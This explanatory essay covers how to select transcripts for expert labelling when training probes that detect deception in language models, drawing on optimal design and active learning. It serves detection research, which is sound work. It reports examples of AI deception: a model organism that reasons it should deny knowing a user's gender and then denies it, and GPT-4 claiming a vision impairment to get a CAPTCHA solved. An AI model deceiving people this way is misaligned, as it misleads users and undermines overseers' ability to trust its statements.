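# Choosing which examples to label when testing whether a language model represents deception or intent

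## What researchers label, and what they hope the labels will show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce a false statement when there is good evidence that they contain the correct information. Researchers would like to detect this by examining the numbers a model computes while it writes, since the text alone may not reveal it. They usually collect transcripts (records of a model's conversations or its work on a task), label each one deceptive or honest, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from those numbers. Labeling deception reliably takes an expert's time. There are several competing ways to choose which transcripts to label, and the choice depends largely on what the researcher wants the labels for.

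### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand long. These lists are the model's activations. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point h in a space of d dimensions, which lets us describe directions in that space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early observation of such a direction: the list for "king" minus the list for "queen" was close to the list for "man" minus the list for "woman", as if one fixed direction stood for gender.

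A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that tracks some property of the input or of the model's state. Researchers have reported directions for sentiment, truthfulness and deception, among many other properties. Some features have another shape. In certain models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that any such finding holds only for a particular model, layer, definition of the property and set of examples.

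To look for a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest standard version is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes for deception as

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here y = 1 means "deceptive". The list w holds one weight for each activation in h, and wᵀh is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. The constant b is added to this sum, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

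Given 400 labelled transcripts and several thousand numbers for each, some choice of w and b will almost always reproduce every label, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. This happens because there are more weights to adjust than examples to fit. A probe's success on its training examples is therefore no evidence that it reflects a real pattern, so researchers score it on transcripts they did not use to train it.

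Researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported values between 0.96 and 0.999 in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Because each comparison uses one deceptive and one honest transcript, the AUROC doesn't account for how rare deception is.

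### Two things the label can mean

"Deceptive" can mean at least two different things, and a study has to pick one before anybody labels anything.

One option is to label knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false, whatever its purpose. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model, given everything that came before its final reply, believes that at least one statement it asserts in that reply is false. The statement doesn't have to be false, because a model could be mistaken and assert something true that it believes is false. The definition excludes misleading statements that the model believes are true.

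Nobody can observe a belief directly, so Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model holds one. The transcript may make the belief clear, as when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. The model may change its answer once researchers remove the pressure or incentive that led it to give a false one. Or the model may have done well on training material that it could not have mastered without learning the fact.

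In *Did you lie?*, for example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to secretly assume that its user is female. (Researchers call a model given a deliberate flaw for testing methods a model organism.) When a user asked for a translation into French, the model used feminine word endings. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information. The label "knowing falsehood" doesn't settle whether the model was trying to achieve anything by the denial.

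Researchers who want to know whether a model misleads on purpose use the label "strategic deception". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites a well-known case in which GPT-4 told a human that it had a vision impairment so that the human would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with an opossum that plays dead. Both mislead, but the poker player would act differently given different beliefs about the opponent, whereas the opossum acts on reflex. An expert applying this label therefore has to judge what the model would have done in situations that never occurred.

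A statement can be a knowing falsehood without being strategic deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) invited a model to play "Wrong Answers Only" and finish a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The model answered that the tower is a trellis for a family of dancing vines, which on the plain reading is a knowing falsehood but deceives nobody. Two published deception probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of such games, sarcastic remarks and rehearsed stage lines. These flags are clearly errors if the probes are meant to detect strategic deception, but they may be correct if the probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods.

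Smith and colleagues describe knowing falsehood as the broader of the two categories. That is mostly right, but a model can also deceive by leaving things out, for instance by concealing its real preferences in a negotiation, and then there may be no false statement to label. So a study that labels only falsehoods will miss some strategic deception, however careful its experts are. (Experts can also disagree about whether a given transcript meets either definition.)

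### Three purposes

The most practical reason to collect labels is to train a detector that flags deception in new transcripts. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that a lie detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, rather than to lying itself. For this purpose, a researcher wants many deceptive examples of varied kinds, together with honest examples that resemble them. The proportions need not match those of the real world.

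Another purpose of labeling is to find out whether the model represents deception at all, meaning whether something in its activations tracks falsehood or intent rather than topic, tone or the wording of the instructions. If every deceptive transcript in the collection opens with an instruction to lie, adding more of them won't help the researcher tell the lie from the instruction. The researcher needs examples in which the model lies without being told to, or is told to lie and doesn't. This can matter a great deal, because some safety arguments rest on claims about a model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They call this the "strong hope" and judge it well out of reach of current methods.

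Researchers also label transcripts to measure how often a finished detector misses deceptive transcripts and how often it flags honest ones. These transcripts must be new to the detector and representative of the ones it will face. If they aren't representative, the researcher must know exactly how the selection differed and correct for it. A collection of unusually hard cases might be excellent for training, but testing on it without that correction would make a decent detector look very poor.

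### What a successful probe leaves open

For several reasons, a probe can predict deception from a model's activations even if the model does not represent deception.

The most common problem is a confound, a property that accompanies the label in the data but isn't what the label is meant to capture. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in roles such as a committed flat-earther. At first, every false answer followed a role-playing instruction and every true answer followed the ordinary one. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the activations at the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" reached an AUROC of 0.901. When the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same role-playing instruction, the same probe's AUROC on the same model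 fell to 0.328, which is worse than guessing, so the probe was not simply tracking truth. In the new arrangement, the true answers were also less probable and less obedient, and the researchers suspect that many probes rely on such properties.

A model computes its activations from its input, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites a result from information theory that no representation carries more information about a target than the input does. So when the transcript gives the lie away, a probe may succeed by recovering what any attentive reader could have seen, even if we could rule out every confound. That is fine for a detector, but it is weak evidence that the model keeps track of its own lying.

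Nor does it follow that the model uses the information. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, a property can sit in the activations at one layer, left over from earlier processing, while no later layer draws on it. One test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations, replacing h with

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and then to let the model carry on from there. If its behaviour changes, that is some evidence that the deleted information mattered, although the deletion may have damaged other things too. If its behaviour stays the same, the researcher has learned rather little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues are strict enough to reserve the word "feature" for patterns that influence behaviour as well as predicting it. They also grant that a safety filter can do without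 any of this, because its job is detection.

A probe's failure is no more conclusive than its success, because the labels may not match the property the model represents. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones in its activations were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy at one layer rose to 99 percent. The model did have a simple representation of the board, but the first labels marked a different property. Something similar could easily happen with deception, because "knowing falsehood" and "strategic deception" are human categories and a model may use different ones.

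### A pool of 100,000 transcripts

Suppose a team has a pool of 100,000 unlabelled transcripts from a model at work. Of these, 500 are deceptive, but the team doesn't know which ones or how many. The base rate, the share of positive examples in the pool, is therefore 0.5 percent. The team's label budget, the number of transcripts it can have an expert label, is 400. We assume for now that the expert is always right. The numbers are invented, but a low base rate is realistic, since Hollinsworth and colleagues observe that models rarely deceive spontaneously.

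If the team spends its whole budget labeling 400 transcripts drawn at random, it will find 400 × 0.005 = 2 deceptive ones on average. The chance of finding none is 0.995 to the power 400, or about 13 percent, and the chance of finding five or more is about 5 percent. The team would need about 600 labels to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one, and 20,000 to find a hundred on average.

Two deceptive transcripts are of little use for any of the three purposes. A probe trained on them will learn whatever the two have in common, which could be their length or their subject. The team cannot use them to separate deception from its confounds, because they differ from the other 398 transcripts in many ways. If the team uses them to measure how much deception a detector catches, the result can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The 398 honest transcripts are more useful, and would give a fair first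 estimate of the rate of false alarms. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 will, on average, score 995 of the pool's honest transcripts higher than a randomly chosen deceptive one.

The team therefore has reason to choose its examples another way, and there are four main proposals. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, selects inputs in advance so that their labels allow the probe's weights to be estimated as precisely as possible. Active learning trains a rough classifier first, then asks the expert to label the transcripts for which its predictions are least certain. A third approach builds matched pairs instead of drawing from the pool. The two inputs in each pair differ only in the part that decides the label, so that rival explanations of a probe's success predict different results. The fourth uses another language model instead of the expert to label a very large and varied collection,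 accepting some mistakes in order to get many more labels.

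## Choosing the inputs that carry the most information

Optimal design is the oldest of the four proposals. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces it from the farm trials of the early twentieth century to the 1950s, when most of its core ideas appeared. It suits problems where every observation is expensive and the researcher has a mathematical model of how observations arise. With such a model, a team can work out how much it would learn from a set of labels before paying for them.

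### Information in a linear model

The calculation is simplest if we pretend for a moment that a label is a number that depends linearly on the activations, plus some random noise. Let x be a transcript's list of activations with a 1 added at the end, and let θ hold the weights w and the constant b together. Then

y = xᵀθ + ε

where the noise ε has variance σ². Suppose the expert labels n transcripts, x₁ to xₙ. The least-squares estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

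(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ) θ̂ = Σ xᵢyᵢ

The product xxᵀ is a square table of numbers, and its entry in row j and column k is the j-th number in x times the k-th. The sum of these tables over the labelled transcripts is the information matrix, M = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. If we now replace each yᵢ with xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ, the error in the estimate comes out as θ̂ − θ = M⁻¹ Σ xᵢεᵢ, and its covariance is

Cov(θ̂) = σ²M⁻¹

The diagonal of this last table holds the variance of each estimated weight. A larger M therefore means a more precise estimate. M contains activations and no labels, so the team can compute it for any 400 transcripts in the pool and compare sets before the expert starts labeling.

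To rank the sets, the team has to reduce M to a single number, using one of several criteria. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which also minimises the average variance of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around θ̂. The predicted label for a transcript x has variance σ²xᵀM⁻¹x, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest such variance over all the inputs under consideration. A team that cares about only one combination of the weights can use c-optimality, which *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) lists alongside the A- and D-criteria.

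A simple example is a straight line with an intercept and a slope, where x is a single number between −1 and 1. The determinant of M is then nΣx² − (Σx)². If the team puts 200 labels at each end, the determinant is 400 × 400 = 160,000. If it spreads the 400 labels evenly, Σx² drops to about 133 and the determinant to about 53,000. If it puts every label at x = 0, the determinant is 0 and the labels can't determine the slope. To compare designs by the number of labels they need, statisticians raise the ratio of the determinants to the power 1/k, where k is the number of parameters. The even spread has an efficiency of (1/3)^½, or 58 percent, so it needs about 1.7 times as many labels as the two-ended design for the same precision.

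The D-criterion is about weights and the G-criterion about predictions, so we might expect a team to have to choose between them. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that it doesn't. In a linear model, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, as long as the team may give any fraction of its labels to any input. Their theorem also supplies a test. Divide M by the number of labels and let d(x) = xᵀM⁻¹x. The average of d(x) over the labelled inputs always equals k, so its maximum can never be less than k, and the design is optimal exactly when the maximum equals k. For the two-ended design above, d(x) = 1 + x², which peaks at 2, the number of parameters. For the even spread, d(x) = 1 + 3x², which reaches 4 at the ends, and that is where more labels would help most. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out how convenient this is, because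 one function is enough to check a design against every possible alternative. (With a whole number of labels the equivalence is only approximate, but the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.)

There are far too many ways to choose 400 transcripts from a fixed pool of 100,000 to try them all, but the team can add transcripts one at a time. Adding x multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x, so the best next transcript is the one whose label the current design would predict least precisely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Experimental Design Networks* that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method. They also note that efficient approximate methods guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best achievable score on a version of the D-criterion.

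### Yes-or-no labels

A deception label is a yes or a no, and a logistic probe converts xᵀθ into a probability p. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the information matrix for this case:

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The new factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a label that the team could have guessed adds very little information. The factor also makes the method circular, because each p depends on θ, which the team is trying to learn. The team can therefore no longer compute M from the activations alone.

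The case with two parameters shows what happens. Suppose the team already has a score x for each transcript, perhaps from somebody else's probe, and wants to learn how the score translates into a probability of deception, p = σ(θ₀ + θ₁x). Suppose also that the truth is θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, and that the team puts half its labels at x = c and half at x = −c. The factor p(1 − p) is the same at both points, and the determinant of M, per label, works out as

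det M = (p(1 − p) c)²

Moving the two points outwards raises c but lowers p(1 − p). The best compromise satisfies c(2p − 1) = 1, which gives c ≈ 1.54 and probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.82 at the two points. Atkinson and Woods use the equivalence theorem to confirm that no other design does better, even with more points. For other values of θ₀ and θ₁, the scores change but the two probabilities stay the same. So with 400 labels, the team wants 200 transcripts near each of the two scores that give these probabilities. The transcripts have to be different, because an expert who is always right will give the same answer when asked about the same one twice.

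If the team puts all 400 labels at p = 0.5, where labels are hardest to predict, it learns where the curve crosses one half but nothing about how steep it is. In this example p equals 0.5 only at x = 0, so about 200 of the labels will come back deceptive whether the slope θ₁ is 0.1 or 10, and the determinant is zero.

The problem is milder for a probe that reads many activations, because the inputs with p = 0.5 form a flat boundary, wᵀh + b = 0, and labels spread along it show how it is tilted. These labels don't determine the common scale of w and b, which sets how fast the probability changes away from the boundary. The scale doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks transcripts, but it matters to anyone reading the probe's output as a probability. In an example with two inputs and equal weights, Atkinson and Woods found that the D-optimal design puts 59 percent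 of the labels at p = 0.5 and the rest at points where p is about 0.12 or 0.88.

### The price of a wrong guess

The simplest way out of the circle is to guess θ and use the design that would be best if the guess were right. Atkinson and Woods worked out how efficient this is for the two-parameter curve when the guessed slope is wrong:

| True slope | Guessed 0.5 | Guessed 1 | Guessed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
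| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 100% |

In the worst entry, 5.72 percent before rounding, the team would need more than 17 times as many labels as with a correct guess. A guessed slope of 0.5 puts the labels at scores of about ±3.1. If the true slope is 2, the probabilities there are 0.002 and 0.998, so nearly every label can be predicted in advance. Guessing too steep a slope requires far fewer extra labels than guessing too shallow a one, so a team that has to guess should lean towards a steep curve.

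Moderate uncertainty about the intercept and slope may not matter much. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, restricted x to values between 0 and 1, guessed 3 for both parameters, and then let each lie anywhere between 2 and 4. The design based on the guess was still more than 99.99 percent efficient. When the range grew to between −2 and 8, its efficiency fell to 93 percent, and the best design used three points instead of two. These results are far more reassuring than those in the table, but they are averages over all the possible parameter values. Restricting x to a narrow range also leaves less room for a disastrous choice, and a probe's scores have no such restriction.

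The team can also work in stages. It starts with a guess at θ, has the expert label a few transcripts, estimates θ again and uses the new estimate to choose the next few. Each choice still assumes that the current estimate is correct, which is questionable when the estimate is based on only a few labels.

### Averaging over what the team doesn't know

Bayesian design replaces the guess with a prior, a probability distribution over all the values θ might have. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with proposing, in 1956, that an experimenter who simply wants to learn should choose the experiment with the greatest expected information. A good modern guide is Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*. Information here means a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of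 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from labeling x is the entropy of θ now, minus the average entropy it will have once the label is in:

EIG(x) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | x, y]

The label isn't known yet, so the average E_y runs over both possible labels, each with the probability that the team currently gives it. The same quantity has another form that is much easier to compute:

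EIG(x) = H[y | x] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Now the first term is the team's overall uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the team knew θ. David MacKay proposed this rule in 1992 for choosing what to label when training a model. It later became popular under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

Suppose many different probes fit the labels collected so far. For one transcript, every probe gives a probability of 0.5. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing which probe is right wouldn't reduce that entropy, so the information gain is 0. For another transcript, half of the probes give 0.95 and the other half give 0.05. The average is again 0.5, but each probe leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. A rule that uses only the averaged prediction, such as uncertainty sampling, can't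 tell these two transcripts apart.

Rainforth and colleagues argue that this approach beats the classical criteria because it accounts for everything the team is unsure about and lets the team update its beliefs consistently after each label. They acknowledge that estimating the expected gain can take a very large amount of computation. This is much less of a problem for a yes-or-no label, which has only two outcomes to add up. The usual procedure is also greedy, meaning that it picks the best next label without planning for later ones. Liu and colleagues note that in a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, maximising the expected information gain is the same as classical D-optimal design with the prior's information added to M.

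### Information that doesn't help predictions

A label can reveal a lot about the parameters and still be useless for the predictions the team cares about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a flexible model of an unknown curve, in which the curve's values at distant points are practically independent. Suppose we want to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but we measure it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², where M is a large number. As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information gained about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

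Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The team first chooses a target distribution, which describes the inputs it will eventually want predictions for. EPIG is the amount by which a label for x is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the label y* of a random target input x*:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*} ( H[y* | x*] − E_y H[y* | x*, x, y] )

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea back to MacKay as well, who had called it the mean marginal information gain.

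Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two scores on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs and a pool of 100,000, the same size as our transcript pool. Each of the 100 runs allowed 50 labels. BALD kept selecting points at the far edges of the pool and did much worse than random choice, while EPIG performed well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more outliers. On a task with handwritten digits, where only 1s and 7s mattered but the pool contained all ten digits, EPIG again did much better than BALD. On three smaller datasets, EPIG was clearly better in some cases and about equal in others.

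It's unclear how far this criticism applies to probes. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that in linear models the parameters and predictions are so tightly connected that learning about one usually means learning about the other. But by the equivalence theorem, a D-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over the whole pool, and in a pool of real transcripts the most uncertain predictions may well be for garbled text or long blocks of code. I expect a team training a detector to do better with EPIG, which averages over the transcripts the detector will be used on.

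The team then has to choose its targets carefully. If it draws them from the pool, 99.5 percent will be honest, and EPIG will mostly measure what a label reveals about honest transcripts. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a way to weight the targets by the current classifier's predictions, so that the two classes appear in whatever proportion the user wants. That could work here, but only once the classifier can partly distinguish deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

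A team that wants to know whether the model represents deception at all cares about the direction w itself, so information about the parameters may be exactly what it needs.

### A probe with 3,584 weights

Everything so far assumes that the information matrix has an inverse. Huan and colleagues call this "invariably the situation of interest in classical design", but it does not hold for a team that trains probes. Suppose the layer computes 3,584 activations for each token, so that the probe has 3,584 weights, ignoring the constant b. Each xxᵀ contributes information about a single direction in the space of weights, so 400 transcripts cover at most 400 directions. The labels provide no information about the other directions, of which there are at least 3,184. The determinant of M is therefore zero for every choice of 400 transcripts, and the plain D-criterion ranks them all equally.

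The logistic factor, p(1 − p), makes the problem worse. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "car", on an image classifier's activations, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. All 148 training sets could be separated perfectly. Logistic regression has no finite solution on such data, because larger weights always fit slightly better. As the weights grow, every fitted p approaches 0 or 1, so every p(1 − p) approaches 0, and so does the estimated information, even in the 400 directions that the labels cover.

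The usual repair is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Penalising the sum of the squared weights is equivalent to assuming a normal prior with some variance τ² for each weight, and the matrix to maximise becomes

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + (1/τ²) I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix always has an inverse, so the criteria work again. But in the directions that the labels don't reach, the prior supplies all the information. However cleverly the team chooses its 400 transcripts, at least 3,184/3,584, or 89 percent, of the prior variance summed over all directions will remain. The predictions may be much better than that figure suggests, because real activations don't spread evenly over all 3,584 directions.

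The prior also strongly affects which transcripts the team selects. With equal variance on every weight, the D-criterion tends to favour transcripts whose activations are large and point in very different directions from one another. If the team first rescales the activations, as many researchers do, and keeps the same prior, it may select quite different transcripts. The selection therefore depends on a choice that most people make for convenience. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no prior in their own probes, reasoning that the distribution of the activations that represent a concept is generally unknown.

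The other fix is to work with fewer dimensions. The team could use all 100,000 unlabelled transcripts to find the 20 directions along which activations vary most, and train the probe on those alone. It would then have 20 labels for each weight, and the classical theory would apply without much trouble. But deception is rare, so it contributes very little to the overall variation, and the team could easily discard the direction that best separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones. Suppose that along some direction honest transcripts have a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive ones are shifted by 4 with the same spread. A probe using this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.998. Yet with 500 deceptive transcripts in 100,000, the shift raises the variance along it only from 1 to about 1.08.

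### When the assumed model is wrong

Optimal design chooses the best inputs for a particular model of the labels, and the results can be poor if that model is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods account for uncertainty within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Their extreme example is linear regression, where the expected information gain about the weights is greatest at the edges of the input range whatever the prior, so the procedure never picks inputs from the middle.

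Suppose that along some direction with values from −1 to 1, transcripts in the middle tend to be deceptive and those at both ends are honest. The team assumes a straight line and labels 200 transcripts at each end. All 400 are labeled honest, so the team fits a flat line that matches every label but misses every deceptive transcript. More labels won't help, because the rule will keep selecting transcripts at the ends. The two-point logistic design has the same weakness. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through any two proportions, so the team can't tell from the labels whether the curve has the wrong shape. Atkinson and Woods warn that designs with as few points as parameters provide no means of checking the model.

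The team can partly protect itself by moving 40 of its 400 labels to the middle of the range. The efficiency of the straight-line design then falls only to √0.9, or about 95 percent, and the expert will immediately discover the deceptive transcripts there. In the pool, where nobody knows which direction to check, the natural equivalent is to choose 40 transcripts at random. This would expose a model that fits honest transcripts badly, but it would probably not expose an unfamiliar kind of deception, because 40 random transcripts contain only 0.2 deceptive ones on average.

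The choice of model also affects what the team can do with its labels later. Expert labels are expensive, so people will want to reuse them, perhaps to train a probe on another layer or to try a nonlinear classifier. A set chosen to be informative about one probe may work poorly for another, and Rainforth and colleagues say that researchers still understand little about this problem. They also acknowledge that simpler rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

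A confound causes a different failure, which can occur even when a linear probe fits the labels well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to detect 148 concepts in images. For horses, for example, they collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples, so that it never saw a horse in training. Across all the concepts, the second probes were right 74 percent of the time on new images, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes, and the two sets of weights pointed in broadly similar directions. Evidently, much of what the ordinary probes had learned was about things that accompany the concept. Choosing images by D-optimality would not have prevented this, because the criterion selects for precise estimates of a probe's weights, whatever property those weights detect.

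## Choosing the inputs the classifier is least sure about

Optimal design needs a model of how labels arise, and it chooses badly when that model is wrong. Active learning needs only the predictions of a rough classifier, which the team retrains as labels come in. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes dozens of variations on it.

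### The loop

For the pool of 100,000 transcripts, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The expert labels a seed set of 40 transcripts.
2. The team trains a probe on all the labels collected so far.
3. The team runs the probe on every unlabelled transcript, and a selection rule turns the outputs into a ranking.
4. The expert labels the 20 transcripts at the top of the ranking.
5. The team adds the new labels to the training set and goes back to step 2. It stops when the budget runs out, or sooner if new labels no longer change the probe's predictions.

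A budget of 400 labels covers the seed set and 18 rounds. The process requires little computing, because the language model has to process each transcript only once. With 3,584 activations per transcript, the saved activations take up about 1.4 gigabytes, and training a new probe on those from a few hundred transcripts takes seconds.

A random seed set probably won't work, because forty random transcripts contain no deceptive ones about 82 percent of the time, and a probe can't learn from a single class. The team therefore needs to add a few deceptive transcripts, perhaps from a model organism or from the top of another probe's ranking. A kind of deception that looks nothing like the seed set may never be selected for labeling.

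### Scoring the pool

The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the transcripts whose labels the current probe predicts least confidently. Zhang and colleagues list three common measures. Least confidence uses the probability of the most likely label, margin sampling uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and entropy sampling uses the entropy of the whole prediction. With only two labels, all three give the same ranking, because each ranks transcripts by how close p is to 0.5. For example, a transcript with p = 0.6 has a top probability of 0.6, a gap of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.97 bits, while one with p = 0.9 has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.47 bits, so all three measures select the first. For a linear probe, the transcripts with p closest to 0.5 are those with wᵀh + b closest to zero. Each transcript contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information matrix,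 and uncertainty sampling maximises p(1 − p) but ignores xxᵀ.

Query by committee uses several classifiers and picks the transcripts on which they disagree most. The team might train ten probes, each on a different random resample of the labeled transcripts, and count their votes on each unlabeled transcript. A 5–5 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 9–1 split has 0.47 bits, so the expert would label the evenly split transcript first. The team can compare the probes' probabilities instead of their votes, which makes the rule behave much like BALD.

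Both rules score each transcript separately, so they can select a batch of near-duplicates. If 30 nearly identical transcripts lie close to the boundary, they could fill a whole batch of 20, and having the expert label all 20 would provide little more information than labeling one.

Core-set selection avoids this by spreading the labels out. It tries to choose a batch so that every transcript in the pool has activations close to those of a labelled one. The usual shortcut is to keep adding the transcript whose nearest labelled neighbour is furthest away. This rule doesn't use the probe's predictions, so it will select odd but obviously honest transcripts.

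BADGE (batch active learning by diverse gradient embeddings) combines variety with uncertainty. For each transcript, it assumes that the probe's predicted label ŷ, either 0 or 1, is correct, and calculates how strongly training on that label would pull on the weights. For a logistic probe, this pull is the gradient

g = (p − ŷ)h

The length of g is the smaller of p and 1 − p, times the length of h. BADGE then draws the batch one transcript at a time, with probabilities proportional to the squared distance between a transcript's g and the nearest g already drawn. Transcripts with confident predictions all have a g close to zero, so once BADGE has drawn one, it rarely draws another. It also rarely draws two near-duplicates, because they have almost the same g.

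*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier comparisons contradict one another about which of these rules is best, and even about whether any of them reliably beats random choice. The theoretical case is much clearer, at least in its simplest form.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose somebody else's probe has scored every transcript. Suppose also that all transcripts above some unknown cutoff are deceptive and all those below it are honest. The team wants to choose a cutoff that misclassifies at most 1 percent of the pool.

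If the team labels n random transcripts, it learns that the cutoff lies between the highest honest score and the lowest deceptive score among them. Each of these scores is typically about 1/n of the pool away from the true cutoff, so the team needs on the order of 100 labels.

Binary search needs about 7 labels. The expert first labels the transcript in the middle of the ranking. If it is honest, the cutoff must be higher, so the expert next labels the transcript three quarters of the way up. Each label halves the range that can contain the cutoff, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128 of the pool, or 0.8 percent. In general, for an error of ε, random labeling needs about 1/ε labels and binary search about log₂(1/ε). Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of a task that takes a million random labels or about 20 chosen ones.

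The rarity of deceptive transcripts doesn't make the search harder here. Since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, the team could use binary search to find the exact cutoff among 100,000 transcripts with 17 labels. That would identify all 500 deceptive transcripts using about 4 percent of the labeling budget.

A similar saving is possible in many dimensions under favorable conditions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and a flat boundary through the centre separates the two classes perfectly. An active learner then needs on the order of d log(1/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for random labeling. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) proved that the exponential saving remains under a small amount of noise, both here and for the threshold, and that the paper's method never needs many more labels than random labeling.

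### Boundaries that cut off a small corner

A boundary through the centre puts half of the inputs in each class, but when the boundary can lie anywhere, one class may be very small and active learning may save no labels. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows this with points on a circle. Suppose either that every point is honest, or that a straight line cuts off a slice containing 1 percent of the points, all of them deceptive. There are 100 such slices that don't overlap. If the expert labels a point honest, the team can rule out the slice containing it but none of the other 99. Whatever selection rule the team uses, it would have to check about half of the slices to have an even chance of finding the right one. So for some linear separators, active learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε, the same as random choice.

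The only hard part is finding the first deceptive point, because the team can then use binary search to locate both ends of the slice. If our 500 deceptive transcripts formed such a slice, the team would need about 200 random labels on average to find one and at most 34 more to find the two ends. That fits within the budget, and the team could skip the 200 random labels if the seed set already contained a deceptive transcript from the slice.

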